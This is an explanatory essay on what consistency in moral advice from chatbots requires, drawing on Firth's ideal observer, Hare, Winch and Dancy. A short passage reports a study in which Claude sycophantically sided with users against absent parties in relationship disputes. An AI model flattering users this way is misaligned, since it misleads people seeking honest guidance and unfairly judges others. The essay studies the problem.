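# Consistency in machine moral advice: what it requires, how it differs from being right, and what it justifies

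## Machine moral advice and the demand that it be consistent

A moral advisor is a person or system that tells someone what they morally ought to do, or may do, in a particular case. Parents, priests, friends and hospital ethics committees have long filled this role. Software now fills it too, mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People often demand that such software be consistent, which means roughly that it should always give the same advice when the moral criteria and the facts are the same. Criteria are the values, principles and priorities used to work out the advice.

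Suppose Clara was late repaying £500 to her sister Ruth, and the two have been quarrelling about it. Each asks the same chatbot whether Clara ought to apologise. Ruth writes that her sister broke a promise to repay her by June and went to the beach before paying up in September. Clara writes that she had promised her sister the money by June, took a holiday in August and settled up the month after. Ruth reads that Clara owes an apology, while Clara reads that she has nothing to apologise for. Both messages report the same promise, delay and holiday, so the two answers cannot both be right. Neither sister will learn of the other's answer unless they compare them.

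Ruth and Clara are invented, but the pattern is familiar to companies that build chatbots. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, studied real conversations for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and found that the model often agreed outright that the other party to a conflict was in the wrong, though it had only the user's account. An automatic classifier marked 25% of conversations about relationships as sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable to the user, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking guidance. In real quarrels, unlike the sisters' dispute over the loan, the two sides usually leave out different facts as well as choosing different words. Where the facts differ, opposite answers may be consistent.

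### How many people ask

Nobody has a reliable count of requests for moral advice, because few people label their questions as moral, but surveys have measured broader uses of AI. In a poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, 21% said they use chatbots for personal guidance, as did 42% of those in Generation Z, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* (November 2026). *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, is based on an Elon University survey conducted in the United States in May 2026. The survey found that 27% of adult internet users turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, including amusement. Of that group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven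 adult internet users.

Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that in roughly 6% the user was asking what to do in their own life. It sorted these conversations under nine subject headings, one of which was ethics. Four others (health, career, relationships and money) accounted for 76% of the total. This doesn't show that moral questions are rare, because the other headings can include them, as when someone asks whether to report a colleague or lend money to a brother. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes long exchanges about spending, dating and careers in which users repeatedly asked questions like "am I doing the right thing" and accepted the model's verdicts as their own standards. Newsday reported that OpenAI's category for casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection made up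 9% of all ChatGPT messages in June 2026, more than double its share in August 2024.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* examined moral advice specifically. Across two studies with 695 Americans, it found that more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from AI, mainly because they were more willing to seek moral guidance from many sources. The studies measured willingness rather than use, but they are evidence against the assumption that only people without other advisors would ask a machine.

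The form of the questions matters as much as their number, because two verdicts on "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" can contradict each other, whereas two lists of what might bear on the question can differ without conflict. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that in two public collections of chatbot conversations, more than 90% of the questions about understanding people or judging conduct were requests for a judgment rather than for help in reaching one. Among 52 volunteers who donated their chat histories, the odds that a personal question was a request for a judgment rose by about 40% a year. The volunteers were few and already regular users, so this growth rate may not hold for everyone.

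### Advisors designed to apply a user's criteria

Philosophers proposed machine moral advisors before chatbots could converse well. The best-known proposal, *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017), begins with someone who cares about the environment and wants to recycle an empty cup. They do not know what the cup is made of, or whether the contents of a particular bin ever reach a recycling plant. Finding out would take too long, so the cup often goes in the wrong bin, and the person falls short of their own standard.

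The software that Giubilini and Savulescu imagine would close that gap. They explain it through an ordinary restaurant app, which takes in information about the city, models it as a map, searches the map for places that are near, cheap and decent, and displays the result. If a user also requires that the restaurant serve only vegetarian food, or only meat from non-intensive farms, the app works the same way, but one of its criteria is now moral, and so is its advice. The advice is conditional, of the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to go to that restaurant." Users who could not state their principles would answer questions about sample cases, and the software would derive a set of rules from their answers. A panel of experts would add "moral filters" to prevent uses such as planning a theft.

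The proposal rests on the hope that software can help with human weaknesses. People lack information, but they also misjudge by their own standards. Giubilini and Savulescu point to people who are committed to equality but whose judgments are still distorted by racial bias. They also point to the military quarantines that followed outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s. Governments imposed nothing similar for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which cause more illness and death but frighten people less. Fear would not distort software's weighing of the risks. The proposal is modeled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake and no passions, and is consistent. The artificial moral advisor would also be detached and consistent, but it would work from each user's values rather than from a single standpoint for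 everyone, as Firth's observer did.

The hope is reasonable for something like the restaurant app, because an engineer has written the rules and the same entries in the same database return the same list. But a program can apply criteria consistently only after someone has settled what they are, and *Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) objects that people do not have a fixed set of values to type in. What they give weight to shifts with experience and context, and the paper regards much of this shifting as a useful feature of human thought, whereas the proposal treats it as a defect. Criteria can also conflict with each other. For example, a user who asks for help in favouring minority-owned businesses might run into a built-in filter against racial discrimination.

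Designers can reduce the problem by narrowing the task. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) start from a transplant surgeon who was woken at three in the morning and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. They consider programming general principles into a computer, but see no good way to choose the principles. They also consider letting a system learn from thousands of human judgments without guidance about what matters, but such a system could not give reasons that people would recognise. Their own method combines the two approaches. Surveys establish which features of patients people regard as morally relevant, such as the number of dependants, and machine learning then models how those features affect people's judgments. Because people are not informed, rational and impartial at three in the morning, the method aims to predict what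 they would decide if they were.

### How a language model produces an answer

Chatbots, by contrast, are built on large language models, programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. The text that goes into the model is called the prompt. It includes the user's question and usually much that the user never wrote, because the surrounding software assembles the prompt and can add standing instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the "harness".

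Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software then picks one at random, with likelier tokens getting proportionally more of the chances. This is sampling. The chosen token joins the text, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

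P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The words a model randomly samples early in an answer can determine the rest. Once an answer has opened with "Yes, you owe her an apology", the likely continuations are reasons for apologising. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, but they sample that reasoning in the same way.

Advice can therefore be inconsistent because of chance or because of wording. If 70% of the answers a model would give to a prompt recommend an apology and 30% do not, two people who send that same prompt will get opposite advice with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. Developers can reduce this probability by lowering the "temperature", which makes the model pick the likeliest tokens more often. But Ruth's and Clara's messages are different prompts, each with its own probabilities, so a lower temperature may only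 make each sister's answer more predictable, without making the two answers agree.

Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model helpful, so developers train it further. People compare or rate sample answers, and the developers adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Models now do some of the rating. To reduce flattery in relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude produce pairs of answers to invented scenarios, and another copy of Claude graded them against a document describing how the model should behave. Such training can change a model's moral advice a lot, but it works by changing probabilities. It does not give the model a list of criteria that it must consult, as the restaurant app must consult its filters.

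In practice people mix the two kinds of advisor. Newsday describes a human resources executive near Kansas City who created an AI "personal coach" for big decisions by uploading a statement of his values and his personality test results. He is very nearly the user Giubilini and Savulescu had in mind, except that his values enter the system as more text in the prompt, where they make some answers more likely without ruling any out.

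### Consequences, duties and the trolley

Much of the research on machine moral advice uses dilemmas, cases in which there is a serious objection to every option. Moral philosophers disagree about how to judge them, and two broad approaches are common. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, look for the act that brings the most welfare overall, counting everyone equally. Deontologists judge an act by duties, such as keeping promises and not killing, which can forbid it even when it would have better results. Some deontologists treat duties as absolute. Kant, for example, seems to have held that it is wrong to lie even to save a friend from a murderer. Others, like W. D. Ross, allow one duty to override another. In the case of Clara's loan, a utilitarian would ask whether an apology would leave the sisters better off, and a deontologist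 would ask whether Clara broke her word.

The standard test cases involve a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Utilitarians tend to accept the sacrifice in both cases. Kantians object to pushing the stranger because it uses a person as a mere means, but the switch case is less clear for them. Most people would turn the switch but would not push. Both cases involve the same numbers of dead and saved, so the majority looks inconsistent to a strict utilitarian, but not to someone who thinks it matters whether you use a person's body to stop the trolley.

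In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) report asking ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, simply whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They reworded the question several times, starting a new conversation each time, and got answers on both sides. These answers influenced people who read them. They count the inconsistency as a clear failure because "Consistency is an uncontroversial ethical requirement" for an advisor. Few would defend a chatbot that reverses its advice when a question is reworded, but the claim still needs testing. Krügel and colleagues ask for the same advice on the same issue, and the trolley cases show how much room there is to dispute whether two issues are the same. An advisor could also be perfectly consistent while giving everyone the same bad advice.

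## The requirement stated exactly

Giubilini and Savulescu define consistency more carefully than Krügel and colleagues do. Their artificial moral advisor is consistent if it gives the same output whenever the moral criteria, the facts it would select as relevant, and the type of advice requested are the same.

The clause about criteria allows for users who care about different things. A vegetarian and a bargain hunter can ask for a restaurant on the same street and get different recommendations. The clause about the type of advice is there because users can ask different questions about the same situation. Suppose a user believes that people must do as much good as they can without great sacrifice. If this user asks what would do the most good, the advisor might suggest giving away most of their income. If they ask what they are morally required to give, it might name a much smaller sum.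 The answers do not conflict, since the best thing a person can do may be more than they are morally required to do.

Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor could rank all the options by how well they fit the user's standards, instead of naming only the best one. An advisor that ranks can be inconsistent in more ways, because two rankings can agree about the best option and disagree about the rest.

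The clause about facts is harder, and it helps to know where it came from.

### From Firth's observer to a working advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu present their definition as a practical implication of the consistency that Roderick Firth attributed to his ideal observer. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, Firth (1951) was trying to explain what moral statements mean, not to design an advisor. According to his formula, quoted by Ben-Moshe in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, to apply a moral term to x is to claim that "Any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way" under certain conditions. This observer is informed, detached and consistent, can picture all the facts at once, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth considered adding love and compassion, but doubted that such virtues necessarily make someone "a better moral judge, however superior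 as a person" (quoted by Campbell (2018) in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*).

An analysis of this kind needs a consistent observer. If the observer's approval makes an act right, then an observer who approved of an apology and later disapproved of it, with nothing else changed, would make the same apology both right and not right. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who disagreed with Firth on other points, listed among the theory's merits that it can explain why people facing a moral decision value advice from those who are knowledgeable, impartial and consistent. *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (Kawall, 2006) reproduces his list.

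Firth's observer has all the facts, so it never has to select among them. Giubilini and Savulescu explain that Firth could not limit it to the relevant facts without first stating what makes a fact morally relevant, which would have assumed part of what he was trying to define. Software cannot collect every fact, so Giubilini and Savulescu let the user's values determine which ones it collects. For example, the advisor of someone who cares about fair pay would look up what a restaurant pays its staff.

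### Who selects the facts

But their definition refers to the facts the advisor would select, and an advisor can select badly. Suppose the chatbot treats the promise, the delay and the trip to the beach as relevant in Ruth's message, but only the promise and the repayment as relevant in Clara's. Because it has selected different facts, its opposite verdicts for the two sisters do not violate the definition.

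Stranger advisors also satisfy the definition. Kawall imagines an ideal observer whose reaction to a white lie varies with the weather on the fifth planet of Alpha Centauri. He sets the case aside as far-fetched because nobody has given a reason why an ideal observer would care about that weather. But an advisor that did care would still satisfy the definition if it gave the same advice about white lies whenever it took the weather there to be the same. An advisor that counted a question's exact wording as a relevant fact could answer any two differently worded questions differently without violating the definition.

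This is less of a problem for software like the restaurant app, because its fixed filters make the selection and rewording can't affect them. A language model isn't guaranteed to give weight to the same facts each time.

The repair is to fix the relevant facts independently of the advisor. Both versions are easier to compare as conditions on a function, which is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input. Let C be the user's criteria and let q be the question as the user puts it, wording included. Hold the type of advice fixed. Let S(q) be the facts in q that the advisor selects as relevant. The original definition requires that some function f satisfy:

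advice(C, q) = f(C, S(q))

Now let R(C, q) be the facts in q that really are relevant by criteria C, whether or not the advisor notices them. The stronger version is:

advice(C, q) = f(C, R(C, q))

Ruth's and Clara's messages contain the same relevant facts in different words. Given one set of criteria, R is the same for both, so the stronger version requires the same answer. If Clara had mentioned a hospital stay that Ruth left out, R would differ and the answers could too. Strictly, a chatbot that samples its answers fails the stronger version whenever it has any chance of giving a different verdict on the same facts, but in practice what matters is how often its verdicts differ.

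Someone still has to decide what belongs in R, and the literature on ideal observers shows that this is hard to do in general. Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, recounts an exchange between Brandt and Firth. Brandt proposed that the relevant facts are those whose absence could change the observer's reaction. Firth replied that this introduces a second, omniscient observer who knows what the first ought to know. Jaśtal concludes that the theory is circular: the observer's reactions determine which facts are relevant, but a reaction is right only if it responds to the relevant facts. Campbell defends a modified form of Brandt's proposal that ranges over the possible sets of facts. Twenty facts form more than a million sets, and Campbell accepts that if the facts are infinite in number, not even an ideal agent could finish the task, but he replies that a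 definition does not have to be a procedure anyone could follow.

Someone testing an advisor doesn't need a definition, only a pair of questions whose differences plainly do not matter by the criteria in use, such as the order in which the sisters' names appear. The next section covers which differences matter. The tester also avoids an objection that Jaśtal takes from the philosopher Jonathan Harrison, who asked why an observer should treat two situations alike merely because they have the same general features. That is a moral question, and Firth's theory leaves moral questions to the observer's reactions. Requiring an advisor to be consistent does not define morality, so the requirement can rest on a moral assumption without being circular.

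### Four kinds of consistency

The stronger version requires a machine to give the same advice when someone repeats a question exactly (repeatability) and when only morally irrelevant features of the question change (invariance).

People who want a consistent advisor often want more than this. They want responsiveness, meaning that the advice changes when a morally relevant feature changes enough for the criteria to yield a different verdict. A four-month delay is worse than a three-month delay, for example, but may call for the same apology. They also want principled consistency, meaning that one set of criteria could support all the advice given across different cases.

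An advisor can have any one of these without the other three. The first four advisors in the table each have just one.

| An advisor on quarrels about money that… | Repeatable | Invariant | Responsive | Principled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| counts the letters in the question and recommends an apology if the number is even | Yes | No | No | No |
| tosses a coin | No | Yes | No | No |
| reverses its answer whenever the question changes in any way, and now and then when it does not | No | No | Yes | No |
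| adopts "the lender is right" or "the borrower is right" at the start of each conversation, depending on luck and on how the user says hello | No | No | No | Yes |
| always answers "do nothing" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The coin-tosser counts as invariant even though it will often give Ruth and Clara different answers, because the wording of their messages doesn't affect the toss. When an advisor answers partly by chance, the sensible test of invariance is whether rewording a question changes the answer more often than repeating it does. A coin passes because the two rates are equal.

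The advisor that sides with lenders in some conversations and borrowers in others is principled only within a single conversation. Within one, every verdict follows from a single crude rule that ignores everything else, including whether the borrower spent August in hospital. Across conversations, its verdicts contradict each other, so no single set of criteria supports them all. Principled consistency is therefore a property of a particular collection of verdicts. An advisor that had it across everything it ever said, including its answers to repeated questions, would also have to be repeatable.

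Principled consistency matters because the stronger version covers only cases with the same relevant facts. Suppose an advisor tells Clara that she need not apologise for repaying £500 three months late, but tells her colleague to apologise for returning a library book a week late. The facts differ, so the advisor has met the requirement, but it is hard to think of criteria that would support both answers. In a deductive argument, it is inconsistent to assert the premises and deny the conclusion. In Gifford Archives' *Moral Beliefs Continued*, the lecturer asks whether anything similar holds for moral attitudes, which he or she takes to be neither true nor false. Something similar seems to hold for advice. If an advisor tells Ruth that everyone who breaks a promise owes an apology, that Clara broke a promise and that Clara owes no apology, Ruth cannot follow the advice, whatever one thinks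 about moral truth.

The weakness of principled consistency is that clever people can find criteria to fit almost any set of verdicts. "Lateness matters for books but not for money" would fit the verdicts for Clara and her colleague. The idea has force only if the user accepts the criteria, or at least somebody would be prepared to defend them.

The last row of the table shows how little consistency requires by itself. An advisor that always answers "do nothing" tells Clara not to apologise, tells the bystander not to turn the switch, and tells a passer-by not to pull a drowning child out of a pond. In the notation above, its f is a constant function. The advisor is even principled, if "never act" counts as a criterion. It never contradicts itself when a user repeats or rewords a question, so it would get a perfect score on a test that only rewords questions and counts changed verdicts.

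### Users with different criteria

Both versions allow f to give different outputs for different criteria, as Giubilini and Savulescu expect it to. A strict utilitarian's advisor would consider only expected utility, meaning the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, while a religious user's advisor would weigh expected utility against religious rules. They also imagine a ready-made Catholic version, which Catholic experts would program for people who want to be good Catholics but are unsure what that involves in practice. If the utilitarian and the Catholic ask whether to tell a kind lie and get opposite answers, the advisor has not contradicted itself, because each answer is conditional on that user's principles and both can be true.

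If Clara sincerely believes that relatives owe each other no apologies over money, and Ruth believes the opposite, an advisor that works from each user's criteria may give the sisters opposite verdicts and still be consistent. It would tell each sister what follows from her own values, but it would not help settle their quarrel.

It also reopens the gap in the original definition. Most people who consult a chatbot never state their criteria, so the model has to guess them from the message. A chatbot that reads Clara's breezy tone and concludes that she puts little value on apologies can then tell her what she wants to hear, and its advice will still count as consistent because the criteria differ. To prevent this, the tester has to fix C as well as R, for example by using criteria that the user stated before the quarrel began. An advisor that had already questioned the user about sample cases,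 as Giubilini and Savulescu propose, would have such criteria on record. They also suggest that the advisor might take account of a partner's values in choices that affect both people. That is reasonable, but it means that the same person has different criteria when booking dinner alone and when booking for two.

The moral filters, such as the one against planning a theft, limit which criteria the advisor will accept. Giubilini and Savulescu do not think these limits commit them to any view about whether morality is relative, because liberal societies already enforce some basic principles, such as the protection of life, on people who reject them. They grant that stealing may be right in rare cases, such as when it saves someone from starvation. Their advisor would be unreliable in those cases, which they think is acceptable as long as users know.

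A filter is therefore part of the criteria, even though the user did not choose it. Someone who believes in stealing bread for the starving will not get the advice that follows from their own principles, but the advice can still be consistent, as long as the filter treats all requests alike. A filter fails this requirement if it blocks a plan to steal a neighbour's car but allows a plan to "borrow" it without asking and never return it.

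### Ties and options that cannot be compared

So far "the same advice" has meant the same verdict, but sometimes more than one option is acceptable. Suppose that Clara wants to give £100 to charity and that, by her criteria, a hospice and a food bank are equally good. A chatbot recommends the hospice on Monday and the food bank on Tuesday. Whether it has been inconsistent depends on what the recommendations meant. If it told her each time that either would be fine and then picked one, its advice has not changed. If it told her on Monday that she *ought* to choose the hospice, it implied that the food bank was not good enough, and it contradicted itself by recommending the food bank on Tuesday.

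Two pieces of advice are therefore best treated as the same when they permit the same options. In the harmless version of the story, the advice permits {hospice, food bank} on both days. In the other version, it permits only {hospice} on the first day and only {food bank} on the second. Anyone who tests chatbots with two-option forced-choice questions has extra work to do, because the format hides the difference between "you must" and "you may as well".

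Some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. A career in nursing and a career as a cellist might be like this for someone suited to both. Philosophers distinguish incomparability from a tie by improving one option slightly, a test that Joseph Raz made prominent in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). If the hospice and the food bank are tied, a sponsor who adds £5 to every gift to the hospice breaks the tie, and only the hospice remains permitted. But a small pay rise for nurses would probably not settle the choice of career, so an advisor could take the rise into account and still permit both careers.

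Advice about incomparable options can still leave a person worse off after several steps. Someone with an offer of the better-paid nursing job asks whether they may turn it down for the cello, and the advisor says yes. Later they ask whether they may give up the cello for the original, lower-paid nursing job, and the advisor again says yes. Both answers follow from the same criteria, but the person ends up in the same career for less money. An advisor that considers each question separately cannot prevent this, so the user has to keep track of their earlier choices.

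### Dilemmas with no permitted option

Every option is acceptable in a tie, but none is in a genuine moral dilemma. Suppose Clara promised to drive Ruth to hospital on Thursday and to look after a neighbour's baby on Friday, and the hospital then moved the appointment to Friday. If neither promise outweighs the other and Clara can find nobody to help, she will break a promise whatever she does.

Some philosophers think that such cases are impossible, because an advisor that recognised one would contradict itself:

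1. Clara ought to drive Ruth.
2. Clara ought to look after the baby.
3. So Clara ought to do both.
4. If Clara ought to do both, she can do both.
5. But she cannot do both.

Philosophers who accept dilemmas have to reject one of these steps. Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), rejected the move to step 3, on the grounds that each act may be obligatory even though doing both is not.

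In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. She illustrates this with a card game in which two players each turn over a card. Black beats red, and high beats low regardless of colour. When a red ace meets a black two, each player wins by one rule and loses by the other. The rules are still consistent, because the deck could have been shuffled so that no such pair came up. The conflict comes from the order of the cards. Similarly, "keep your promises" is a consistent rule, and Clara's conflict comes from the hospital's timetable.

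The test works better if it also requires the world to contain occasions for following each rule. Otherwise "keep every promise" and "break every promise" would wrongly pass together, because people could obey both in a world where nobody made promises. With this requirement, the pair fails, because nobody can both keep and break the same promise. "Keep every promise" still passes by itself, since people could make promises that never happen to clash.

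Marcus's test applies to an advisor's criteria, not to its answers. An advisor with consistent criteria can still handle Clara's dilemma inconsistently. It might tell her in one conversation that she ought to drive Ruth and may let the neighbour down, and tell her the reverse in another. The consistent response is to tell her each time that both promises bind her and that she will owe somebody an apology. In the terms used for ties, the set of permitted options is empty and should stay empty each time she asks. Marcus also thought that dilemmas give people a reason to arrange their lives so that fewer arise, so a good advisor might add that Clara should make fewer promises.

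### One advisor at one time

Firth's formula refers to *any* ideal observer, so it requires all ideal observers to agree. Brandt doubted that they would. According to Jaśtal, Brandt relied on research in ethnology and psychology, which he took to show that people from different cultures could have the same information and detachment and still react differently. Firth answered that no such research could rule out that actual disagreements come from ignorance, self-interest and failure to understand other people. Jaśtal thinks neither side can win, since nobody can test how an ideal observer would react.

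The consistency requirement avoids this dispute because it applies to each advisor separately. If ChatGPT tells Clara to apologise and Claude tells her not to, given the same criteria and facts, at least one of them is wrong, but neither has been inconsistent.

The requirement also applies only at a given time, so an advisor may change its view for good reasons, and so may a user. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice will lead people to rethink their principles. In their example, an advisor recommends that a would-be altruist give half their income to charity, and the altruist settles on a third. The advisor then has new criteria and should not repeat its old advice.

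For a chatbot, "one time" is best taken to mean one version of the model, with the same settings and standing instructions, answering each question in a new conversation. Within a conversation, the earlier messages become part of the prompt, and they may contain new facts. If the chatbot says Clara should apologise and she replies that Ruth had agreed to wait until September, it has a reason to change its answer, but it has none if she replies only that she is annoyed.

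## When two moral cases count as the same

No two moral cases are exactly alike. If Clara's colleague Omar also borrowed £500 from his sister, took a holiday and paid her back three months late, the two cases would still involve different people in different houses. A consistency requirement that covered only identical cases would apply only when someone asked about the same case twice. To apply it more widely, someone has to say which differences are relevant, meaning that they can justify different moral verdicts.

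### Supervenience

Most moral philosophers accept supervenience, the thesis that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. *Supervenience in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that a second embezzlement could be right if it matched the first in every other way, including how much the manager took, how much the customers trusted the manager, and all the consequences.

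"Some other way" is hard to define. If moral differences themselves count, the thesis is trivial. If only natural differences count, someone could object that two acts might be alike in every natural respect but differ in how they involve a god. If all non-moral differences count, the thesis is a problem for people who think goodness simply is pleasantness, because on their view two situations could differ only in pleasantness, and therefore in goodness. These difficulties matter little for Clara's case, which differs from Omar's in many ordinary ways.

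Supervenience is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a chatbot tells one person to apologise and tells another that he need not. Supervenience requires only that the two cases differ in some non-moral way, and a difference in shoe size is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supervenience claims state that properties vary together without explaining why they do. An advisor needs that explanation, because its advice should depend on the facts that make an apology due.

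The thesis also has a weak and a strong version. Under weak supervenience, cases that match in their other features match morally within any one possible world, but the pattern can differ between worlds, so acts might be right in one world whenever they maximise happiness and in another whenever they satisfy Kant's principles. Strong supervenience requires matching cases to match morally across worlds too. An advisor that sides with every lender in some conversations and every borrower in others satisfies something like the weak version, with conversations in place of worlds. Users who compare their answers will want the strong version, because it requires matching cases to get the same verdict in every conversation.

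A further, more useful restriction is that moral properties depend only on repeatable properties, meaning those that more than one person can have. If this is right, as seems plausible, the fact that Clara broke a promise might justify a verdict, but the fact that she is Clara never could, because only one person can be Clara.

### Universalizability

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, found a similar idea in the Golden Rule, "Do to others as you would have them do to you," but thought the wording imprecise. A thief who wants an accomplice and would gladly be one in return is following the rule. People's circumstances or natures may also differ, so it isn't always right for them to do to others what others may rightly do to them. For example, a parent may send a child to bed, but the child may not send the parent.

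The strict principle in Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* is negative. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it can't be right for A to treat B that way merely because they are different people. Some difference in their natures or circumstances must reasonably justify the difference in treatment. Sidgwick concluded that anyone who judges an act right for themselves implicitly judges it right for everyone like them in the important respects.

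R. M. Hare made this idea central to his moral theory under the name of universalizability. Applied to Clara, the argument runs:

1. Someone who judges that Clara ought to apologise has reasons, such as the broken promise and the holiday.
2. They can state these reasons without naming anyone: a borrower promised to repay a sister by a certain date, missed it, and took a holiday before paying.
3. In giving these reasons, they accept the principle that any borrower in such a case ought to apologise.
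4. Omar is a borrower in such a case, and nothing else about his case makes a relevant difference.
5. So they are committed to judging that Omar ought to apologise.

Sidgwick's principle supports the second premise because it rules out treating the mere fact that someone is Clara as a reason. The third premise is Hare's. *Moral Argument* (Bennett, 1960) explains that Hare held a judgment to be moral only if the person making it accepts a universal principle that, together with the facts, entails it. On Hare's view, someone who accepted all four premises but denied that Omar owed an apology would be misusing the word "ought".

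Hare's best-known illustration also involves debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. B is inclined to say that he ought to have A locked up. If he says so, he has to accept that C ought to have B locked up too, which he will probably be reluctant to do.

This does not prove that imprisoning A is wrong. Hare (1963), in *Freedom and reason*, insisted that universalizability is a thesis of logic and that nothing substantially moral follows from it. B can stay consistent by agreeing that C should imprison him. Hare called people who would go that far fanatics, and gave the example of a Nazi who would want to die if he turned out to be Jewish. B can also look for a narrower principle. "Imprison any debtor with a red beard" names nobody, but if A had a red beard and B was clean-shaven, it would apply to A and not to B. To block this move, B's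 critics have to show that beards are irrelevant. Logic alone cannot show this, so the fourth premise needs a theory of relevance.

### Winch and Captain Vere

Peter Winch objected to universalizability itself in *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965). His example was Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, the story of a sailor on a British warship in 1797, soon after mutinies in the fleet. The master-at-arms falsely accuses Billy of plotting a mutiny. Billy's stammer keeps him from answering, so he hits the man and accidentally kills him. Captain Vere believes Billy is innocent before God but argues for conviction, which carries the death penalty, and Billy is hanged.

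Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and concluded that he could not have condemned a man he thought innocent, but he did not conclude that Vere acted wrongly. Suppose two people are in situations that are not relevantly different. One says that an act is right for him to do, and the other says that it is wrong for her. Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, quotes Winch's claim that "it can be that both are correct". Winch thought that what is right for someone can depend on what is morally possible for that person, which people may discover only when they have to decide. He denied that thinking an act right makes it right. The Montreal Review notes that he exempted only a certain class of first-person judgments from universalizability.

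The simplest reply is that Winch's character is a relevant difference. Sidgwick expected differences in people's natures to matter. He also held that no act can be absolutely right if the person doing it believes it to be wrong, so condemning Billy could not have been absolutely right for someone with Winch's convictions. Universalizability would still hold, because anyone else with those convictions ought to refuse too. But Clara could then say that apologising is not morally possible for someone like her. Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why Winch's horror at hanging an innocent man is a relevant difference and Clara's pride is not.

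Lilian Alweiss replied that Winch had misread the case. She thought Vere faced a clash between a moral duty and a political one, a reading that Lynette Reid disputes in *The Ethical and the Political in the Dilemma of Winch's Vere* (2019). Alweiss argued in *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) that people face moral dilemmas only when moral theory fails to provide an answer. If she is right, Vere's case is no evidence against universalizability when theory does provide an answer, as it presumably does for most late repayments.

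Thomas finds Winch's description of the case convincing, but he also believes that moral judgments can be knowledge and that moral reasons are impartial. He adapts the example so that both judges agree about the values at stake. The philosopher David Wiggins had suggested that such values may be too different in kind to determine a single verdict. Thomas instead separates two aspects of a moral reason. One is a belief about what is valuable in the situation, which is true or false. The other is a maxim, or rule for one's own action, which depends more on the position of the person acting but must still be impartially acceptable. Two people could then agree about the values but act on different maxims.

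In *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, Cowley (2006) thinks nobody has refuted Winch, but grants that Winch used "moral rightness" ambiguously and needs a strong defence against the charge of relativism.

Even if Winch was right, his argument does not excuse inconsistent advisors. He exempted people who are deciding what they themselves must do. A chatbot is not making that kind of decision when it tells one captain that he must convict and another, on the same facts, that he must acquit. If the two captains could rightly decide differently, the consistent advice is to tell both that they may convict or acquit, or to first ask both what they could bring themselves to do and then advise them.

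### Particularism

Jonathan Dancy's particularism challenges moral principles everywhere, not just in the certain personal decisions covered by Winch's exception. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy argued that a feature that favours an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. If you have borrowed a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it. But if you learn that your friend stole it from the library, Dancy thinks the borrowing gives you no reason at all to return it to your friend, not even one that other reasons outweigh. Similarly, someone's enjoyment of an act usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's enjoyment makes torture worse.

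Dancy also distinguished reasons from the conditions that allow them to operate. Clara's promise is a reason for her to repay Ruth, but it would not be one if somebody had forced her to make it. The absence of force is a condition for the promise to count, not a second reason to repay. Two cases can therefore contain the same promise and the same delay and still call for different verdicts. A tester who wrote down only the reasons would overlook the difference.

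Defenders of principles reply that Dancy describes the reasons too briefly. Perhaps the real reason to return a book is that its rightful owner lent it to you, and that always counts in favour of returning it. In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that even if a consideration counts for an act in one case and against it in another, principles can allow for this by including their own exceptions, as in "enjoyment counts in favour of an act unless it is enjoyment of someone's suffering". Dancy doubted that anyone could complete the list of exceptions.

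Even if Dancy is right, a repeated question about exactly the same facts calls for the same verdict, because he accepted supervenience. Testers could still require invariance, but they could no longer rely on a general list of irrelevant features. They would have to argue, for each pair of questions, that the difference between them is irrelevant. The order of two names makes no difference to a quarrel between sisters, for example, but it might in a will.

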